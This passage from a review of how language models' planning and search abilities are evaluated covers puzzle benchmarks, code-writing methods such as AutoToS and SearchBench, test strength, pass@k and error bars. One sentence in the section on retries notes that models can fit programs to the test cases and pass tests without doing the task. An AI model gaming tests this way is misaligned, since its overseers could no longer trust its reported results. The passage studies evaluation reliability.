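3. Use the final number that came up least often as the target.

The researchers tested three models from 2024 on the new four-number puzzles and on the usual 24 Game collection from a public website. They asked for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, or used Tree of Thoughts, in which a program repeatedly asks the model to suggest and judge partial solutions. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, first for the old puzzles, then for the new ones.

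| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 47 / 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 48 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 / 1 | 18 / 4 | 28 / 4 |

Accuracy fell in every case. The researchers suggest that the models had seen the old puzzles in training and that earlier results on the 24 Game may partly reflect memorization.

But the new puzzles were probably also harder, because the researchers deliberately gave them few solutions by choosing the rarest target. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 possible search paths in a four-number game, and a model is much less likely to find a correct path if only a few exist. A fairer comparison would match old and new puzzles by their number of solutions. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop from 48% to 12% comes from memorization.

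The same three models did well when they wrote code with AutoToS. They needed about four calls on average to produce a successor function and a goal test that passed, and every solution their programs found was valid. With depth-first search, the programs reliably solved the small instances. They did worse on lists of about 7 to 17 numbers, where the search sometimes ran out of memory, but better again on longer lists. Katz and colleagues found the same pattern in puzzles generated by other methods but could not explain it.

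DeepSeek V3 could describe the rules of Countdown correctly but solved only 4% of the smallest new puzzles by reasoning in text. For these models and this game, it is fair to say that the computer running the generated program did the searching.

### What a changed puzzle can rule out

Testing on new puzzles is a good control for memorization when a model answers in text, because the model cannot have memorized a plan for a puzzle that did not exist during training. The control works poorly when the model writes a program, because a memorized program for the 24 Game would work on any new set of four numbers. The same program would need only a different target to solve four-number Countdown.

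Changing the names makes it harder for a model to recall the right program. In *Programming Puzzles* (2021), OpenAI's Codex solved a version of Tower of Hanoi that did not mention the puzzle's name. It added a link to the Wikipedia article, which contains a similar program, and adapted the code to a different way of representing the disks. When the researchers replaced the word "disks" in the variable names, Codex no longer seemed able to solve the puzzle. GPT-4's generalized plans also mostly failed without meaningful names.

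Renaming is a weaker control for newer models, which can recognize a familiar problem from its structure. A drop in the score after renaming is also ambiguous, because the original names may have given the model useful information as well as helping it recall a known solution.

Changing a puzzle's rules is the best of these controls for code, because a solution copied from the standard puzzle will be wrong. SearchBench did this, and some of GPT-4's errors look as if they were recalled from the standard puzzle, such as the wrong final order in the sliding-tile game. Reasoning models can make this kind of mistake too. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that changing one phrase in a school-level problem could lower the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%.

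Even when a puzzle's rules change, a model can reuse a standard A* loop and rewrite only the parts specific to the puzzle. Human programmers often do this, and it takes some understanding of the new problem. But a correct A* loop is little evidence that the model could have devised A*.

### Planning in text with newer models

Newer models plan much better in text than GPT-4 did. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models received the PDDL files and wrote the plans themselves, without tools, and the program VAL checked every plan. The researchers then repeated the test with all names replaced by random strings.

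| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core, while the models needed far more computing power. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

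The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, an older collection that many studies use. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for Miconic, the domain about lifts. So a model can sometimes write a long plan, although Miconic plans repeat much the same few steps.

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. It solved 7 fewer tasks in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If memory of the familiar domains had kept its score up, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognize. The equal losses support the researchers' view that its ability does not come only from recalling a domain, but they don't rule out recall completely, since the model may have used a familiar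 strategy without naming the domain.

The models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks and 44 of the Childsnack tasks, but only 15 tasks in Sokoban, which has many dead ends. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 Sokoban tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the direct heuristics in Pereira and colleagues' experiment, so its results in text and code can be roughly compared. Hill climbing with those heuristics solved about 69% of the test tasks in the same eight domains, and the model solved 68% in text. The tasks and time limits differed, but Gemini did not show the large advantage that GPT-4 got from writing code. Writing code still takes much less inference, because the model writes one heuristic for the whole domain but has to reason through each task separately in text.

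On easier tasks, how much an external planner helps depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models that answer PlanBench tasks directly with a system in which they write PDDL for a planner. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% either way. GPT-5-mini rose from 77% to 92%, and GPT-5.4 also improved considerably, reaching 100% on three of the four task sets.

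Other recent results are less favourable. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine families of puzzles and models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, still reports a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues (2026) tested separate planning skills, such as listing the actions possible in a given state. A successor function does the same thing, but here the model has to do it in text. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%.

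A model can also write a correct plan without searching. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) calls this kind of fixed routine "scripting" and distinguishes it from "simulation", in which the model tracks what is true after each action. A validator accepts plans from both, so the solve rate does not show which one the model used.

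### Scoring the search itself

Researchers can look for signs of search in the model's written reasoning. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this using life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which the player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. A promising move may fail against the opponent's best reply, so a player usually has to compare several moves and check the replies to each.

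The researchers used 600 problems at three levels of difficulty. In one version the model chose from four first moves, and in the other it had to find the move itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro then converted each model's reasoning into a tree, with a branch for every first move the model considered. Human experts checked 300 samples and agreed with 93% to 98% of the conversion.

The main score, Search Efficiency, is:

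100 × [0.5(1 − W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1 − R)]

W is the share of effort that went into wrong first moves. F is higher if the model tried the correct move first, and R is higher the later it considered that move. A model that tries the correct move first but spends 60% of its effort on wrong first moves scores 20 + 30 + 20 = 70.

For comparison, the researchers ran an unguided tree search and KataGo, a strong Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by Search Efficiency.

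| Player | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided tree search | 33 / 36 | 5 / 13 | 1 / 13 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52 / 40 | 28 / 26 | 4 / 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 / 47 | 65 / 47 | 19 / 15 |
| KataGo | 97 / 97 | 49 / 53 | 42 / 42 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that most models search more like the unguided program than like KataGo. This is clearest on the hard problems. On the easy problems without options, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the correct move more often than KataGo, although its Search Efficiency was slightly lower.

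The researchers do not discuss a baseline for the scores with four options, but one is needed to interpret them. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 25%, and several models were within a few points of that on the medium problems. A model that considered the four moves in random order, with equal effort on each, would have an expected Search Efficiency of about 30, assuming R rises evenly from 0 for the first move to 1 for the last. In this version, every language model had a Search Efficiency between 30 and 40, except Gemini 3.1 Pro on the easy problems.

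Bai and colleagues also found that Search Efficiency follows accuracy more closely than a score based on token count does. This agreement is partly built in, because the formula rewards a model for finding the correct move early and staying with it. A model that remembered the correct move and considered no others would score 100 without searching. The score measures how well a model directs its attention, whether through good judgment, search or memory.

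Gemini and some other commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so their trees may leave out branches the model explored. The researchers therefore treat the summaries as visible output, not as a full record of how the model reached its answer.

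## How to read a pass rate: test strength, retries and the number of programs

The same five programs can get very different scores depending on the measure. In one set of AutoToS trials, Cao and colleagues had DeepSeek-CoderV2 write five Sokoban programs without using the partial soundness test, and all five passed every remaining test. One program solved all 11 puzzles and the other four solved none. The pass rate was 100%, the mean solve rate 20%, and the best-of-five score 100%.

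### The experiments side by side

The table covers the main experiments in which a model wrote code for planning.

| Experiment | What the model wrote | What the tests checked | Who supplied the tests | Attempts allowed | Programs behind the score | Final plans validated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBench with MSMT | A* program | It runs, returns a list, and the elements have the right type | Researchers | Retries up to a limit; GPT-4 needed up to 13 | 11 search functions | Yes, including cost |
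| Thought of Search | Successor function and goal test | No fixed tests; a person judged the code | The person | Revisions until the person accepted the code | 20 (five per puzzle) | Unclear |
| AutoToS | Successor function and goal test | Known goals, non-goals and successors; some illegal state changes; time limits | Researchers | Ten calls per function | Five per model and puzzle | Yes |
| Silver and colleagues | Generalized plan | It solves small training tasks | Researchers, using a plan validator | Four revisions | Ten per domain | Yes |
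| Stein, Hodel and colleagues | Strategy, then generalized plan | It solves six small tasks | Researchers, using a plan validator | Three programs with six revisions each | 51 per model (17 domains, three runs) | Yes |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Heuristic | How many training tasks the planner solves with it | Researchers | 25 heuristics, no revisions | Eight per model, chosen from 200 | Not needed; the planner returns only valid plans |
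| Pereira and colleagues | Heuristic | Hill climbing cannot get stuck on the training tasks | Researchers, using a search script | Ten repairs | 30 (ten domains, three runs) | Not needed, for the same reason |

Nearly all of these studies validated the final plans or used a planner that cannot return an invalid one, so their solve rates are reliable counts of valid plans. It is less certain how much passing a test shows about a program, or how much the score would change if the model wrote its programs again.

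### How often a passing program is right

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are correct, and correct programs always pass the test. If half of the 80 wrong programs also pass, 60 programs pass in total, and one in three of them is correct. If the test is stricter and only 5% of the wrong programs pass, 24 programs pass in total, and five in six of them are correct.

In general, if r is the share of programs that are right and w is the share of wrong programs that pass, then:

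P(right, given a pass) = r / (r + (1 − r)w)

The same programs have a pass rate of 60% on the weaker test and 24% on the stricter one. Pass rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if their tests were equally strict.

The same tests are also more informative about a single program when the model is usually right. If 80 of the 100 programs are right, a program that passes the weak test is still right eight times in nine.

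Correct programs can also fail. The successor function that Katz and colleagues publish for the 24 Game would fail a completeness test, even though a search that uses it misses no solution. If the strict test also rejected half of the correct programs, 14 programs would pass, and 10 of them would be correct.

Nobody has measured r and w for SearchBench, but its results show what share of the passing programs led to good plans. All 11 of GPT-4's search functions passed the three unit tests. Ten led to at least some correct plans, but only six ever led to an optimal one.

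The errors that AutoToS detected suggest why such simple tests miss so many errors. Cao and colleagues sorted them into ten categories, and most were illegal or missing successors. Only three were searches that timed out, and two were successor functions that took too long. SearchBench's tests check for crashes, timeouts and output of the wrong type, so they would probably have missed most of what AutoToS detected.

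### Studies of weak tests

Research on ordinary programming exercises has measured this problem more directly. EvalPlus (2023), the best-known early example, added many more test inputs to the HumanEval exercises. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) reports that the extra tests lowered models' scores by 19.3% to 28.9%.

Too few tests can also inflate the scores of later models. *OJBench* (2025), a collection of programming competition problems, reports that every model's score, including those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell as the number of test cases grew. A program has to pass every test, so adding tests can never raise the score. If the score falls, some incorrect programs had passed the smaller set of tests, so the earlier score was too high.

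*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures w, the share of wrong programs that pass. Adding generated tests reduced the average w from 8.27% to 2.11%. If 20% of a model's programs are right, this raises the chance that a passing program is right from 75% to 92%. On 134 of 257 problems, the stricter tests also rejected some solutions known to be correct, and the researchers later removed some problems for this reason.

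*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on repairing faulty programs, reports a more reassuring figure. The researchers took 216 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to the official judge of the programming site LeetCode, which has a fuller set of hidden tests. The judge rejected four of them (1.85%).

The researchers call the 1.85% a false-positive rate, the name the previous study uses for w, but the two quantities are different. The 1.85% is the share of passing programs that are wrong, and it can be low because the tests are strict or because the models are good. If 90% of all repairs were right, tests that passed one in six wrong repairs would give almost the same figure. The result is good evidence that the passing repairs were mostly right, but weaker evidence that the tests would screen a less capable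 model's programs well.

### Testing the tests

One way to measure a test's strength is to write wrong programs on purpose and count how many pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does this for SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. It generates plausible but incorrect fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. It also looks for code that a fix affects but no existing test runs.

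The AI agents in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) write incorrect solutions to try out their tests, and they list all the smallest cases of a problem. The study's raw list contains 4,013 competition programs that had been accepted but later failed at least one set of tests. The researchers had not yet certified these failures, and calculating an error rate would require the total number of accepted programs. The agents' tests missed 41 of the programs, which failed only when the researchers reran the official tests.

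Researchers could do the same for planning code, using faults that models have already produced. Three faults from AutoToS show how this might work:

| Fault in the successor function | Partial soundness test | Completeness test |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Game: drops duplicate numbers | Fails it | Fails it |
| Sokoban: lets the player or a box enter a square with a box in it | Fails it | Can pass |
| Blocksworld: lets the arm lift a second block, and the first one disappears | Passes | Can pass |

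A simple extra test would catch the Blocksworld fault by checking that the total number of blocks, including any block in the arm, is the same before and after each action. Three faults are too few to estimate w, but with a larger collection of faults for each puzzle, researchers could report w along with the pass rate.

### Tests written by models

People wrote the tests in the planning experiments. Cao and colleagues suggest that a language model could write them instead, and hope that models will one day write the partial soundness tests too. This would save work, but models may overlook the same unusual cases in their tests as in their programs.

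Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, looked for such blind spots in 14,320 test files. They had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, write tests for 895 complex functions in the programming language Java, using four methods. About 72% of the files compiled, ran and passed on the original code. The researchers then checked which kinds of input these tests covered:

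| Kind of input | Share of applicable cases covered |
|---|---|
| True and false values | Over 93% |
| Empty text or lists | 38.8% |
| Missing values ("null") | 34.8% |
| Negative numbers | 23.8% |

The models mostly tested normal inputs and rarely checked what a function does when something goes wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.10 for code that handles errors. Tests for a second set of simpler functions had the same gaps, but they were smaller.

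Similar cases matter in planning, although these were not search programs. The AutoToS tests for the 24 Game include an empty list and successors with negative numbers, the kinds of input that the models often left out. The Blocksworld fault appears only when the arm is already holding a block, so a test of an ordinary move would not reveal it.

Another 623 of the test files, about 4%, expected a result that the original function does not return. In a system like AutoToS, a wrong expectation could do more harm than a missing test, because the script would reject a correct successor function and the model would receive feedback to change it.

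### Different uses of extra attempts

Studies that allow several attempts per problem often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k programs and see whether any passes, but the result varies a lot from one trial to the next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* instead generates a larger number of programs, n, counts the c programs that pass, and calculates:

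pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k programs in which none passes. If fewer than k programs failed, every group contains at least one that passes, so pass@k is 1.

Suppose a model writes 20 programs and four pass. There are 15,504 possible groups of five programs, and 4,368 of them contain only failures, so the formula estimates pass@5 as 1 − 4,368/15,504, or about 72%. This formula is right on average. Using the 20% pass rate to calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 67%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

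One of the five Sokoban programs described at the start solved every puzzle. If we count only such programs as correct, n = 5 and c = 1, so pass@1 is 20%, pass@2 is 40% and pass@5 is 100%. Best-of-five reporting corresponds to pass@5. When k equals n, the score is 100% whether one program works or all five do.

MSMT instead keeps the first attempt that passes the unit tests, so its success depends on how well those tests separate right programs from wrong ones. The next table gives the probability of ending up with a right program, assuming that attempts are independent. It continues the example in which 20% of programs are right and right programs always pass.

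| Use of attempts | Half of wrong programs pass | 5% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no tests | 20% | 20% |
| Up to five attempts, keep the first that passes | 33% | 62% |
| Up to 20 attempts, keep the first that passes | 33% | 83% |
| Five programs, with a perfect way to recognize a right one | 67% | 67% |

Allowing 20 attempts instead of five helps with the strict test but makes no difference with the weak one, because a program nearly always passes the weak test within five attempts and the process then stops. Claims about the value of retries should therefore include a description of the tests. In SearchBench, more attempts could not have repaired the water-jug program, because the first version had already passed.

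Pass@k and this table assume independent attempts, so neither applies directly to AutoToS or the generalized plans, where the model revises its code after seeing what went wrong. Feedback can improve each version, but it can also lead the model to fit the program to the few cases in the tests. More generally, models can pass tests without doing the task the tests were meant to check.

### How much 1,107 instances reveal

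GPT-4's 57.1% with MSMT comes from 1,107 instances, but about 100 instances of each puzzle type share one search function. If the results were independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, would be:

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 1,107) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

If all the instances of a type succeed or fail together, the 1,107 results contain only as much information as 11. Replacing 1,107 with 11 in the formula gives a standard error of about 15 points.

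The truth is somewhere in between, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for such cases. It increases the standard error according to how strongly results within a group rise and fall together. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected error was three times the simple one. If every group has m instances, and any two instances in a group have the same correlation ρ, Miller's formula reduces to:

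corrected error = simple error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For SearchBench, m is about 100:

| Correlation within a puzzle type (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent instances | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,107 | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 101 | 4.9 points |
| 0.4 | 27 | 9.5 points |
| 1 | 11 | 14.9 points |

The rates that Borazjanizadeh and colleagues report for each puzzle type suggest that ρ is about 0.4. MSMT's correct rates range from 0% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Dividing this by the square root of 11 gives a standard error of about 10 points, and a 95% interval for the score from roughly 36% to 79%.

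This calculation treats the 11 puzzle types as a random sample of all the puzzles the researchers might have used, with one program for each. They did not choose the puzzles at random, so the interval is only a rough guide. The interval matters for claims about how well GPT-4 writes search programs in general, but someone interested only in how these 11 programs did on these instances can use the 57.1% without it.

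The improvement from MSMT remains convincing. The correct rate was higher than with A* prompting for 10 of the 11 puzzle types and zero under both methods for the other. The average gain was 40 points, with a standard error of about 8. The comparison with o1-preview is less certain. GPT-4 with MSMT scored 19 points higher than o1-preview writing code, but that difference is only about twice the standard error of GPT-4's score alone.

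Even the corrected error can be too small when there is little data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this on simulated results where they knew the true score. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. With small groups of related questions, both the simple and the corrected intervals were too narrow. Only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups was reliable at every size they tried.

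The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for any perfect score, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. If a program solves all 11 Sokoban puzzles, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, runs from 74% to 100%. For nine successes in ten conversations, roughly what Silver and colleagues found for the Delivery domain, it runs from 60% to 98%.

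SearchBench would benefit from more programs per puzzle, up to a point, but hardly from more instances of the same puzzles. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and each answer is either right or wrong. Two answers per question instead of one reduce the variance, the square of the standard error, by a third. Four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

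If puzzle types behaved like those questions, writing five search functions per type would reduce the standard error from 15 points to about 10. Reducing it to 5 points with one function per type would take about 100 puzzle types. Writing several functions for the same puzzle also helps measure how much luck was involved in writing them, while adding puzzles tests whether the result holds beyond the original 11.

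### When a score measures planning ability

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to assess tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly treat a good benchmark result as the ability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence that could justify inferring an ability from a benchmark result, and each leads to a requirement for planning scores.

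A test's tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability it measures, a property called content validity. Planning includes working out what each action does, choosing a strategy, keeping track of states, abandoning routes that fail and comparing costs. Thought of Search and AutoToS test mainly the first of these. SearchBench covers more, but a score that counts correct plans leaves out the comparison of costs. The optimal rate of 28.6% better reflects what its puzzles require. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles have fully known states and predictable actions, so a perfect score on them is no evidence about planning under uncertainty.

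Gaps in coverage can matter a lot. Rahman and colleagues had seven models write Python classes, which are larger units of code than single functions. The models got 84% to 89% right on an existing set of artificial exercises, but only 25% to 34% on classes from real software projects. They did about equally well on code they had probably seen in training and on newer code, so unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the difference. Results on puzzles may be just as poor a guide to how well models plan deliveries or hospital schedules, but only a direct comparison could settle that.

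Scores should also agree with other tests of the same ability, but the evidence that they do is mixed. DeepSeek V3 did far better at the number game Countdown in code than in text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro planned about equally well in text and with its own heuristics. A useful study would test many models on the same problems in text and in code and check whether the same models do best in both.

Finally, SearchBench scores are an imperfect measure of planning because they partly reflect other skills, such as careful programming. With A* prompting, GPT-4 missed most of its possible successes on the trampoline puzzle because it left the starting position out of the route. A small correction to the code could have fixed this without changing the strategy.

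Researchers could measure how much programming skill affects the pass rate by giving each model the complete strategy, including a correct heuristic, and asking only for the code. If the scores still differed as much and ranked the models in the same order, the original test would mainly be measuring how well they program. If the differences mostly disappeared, that would be evidence that the original scores depended on finding the strategy.
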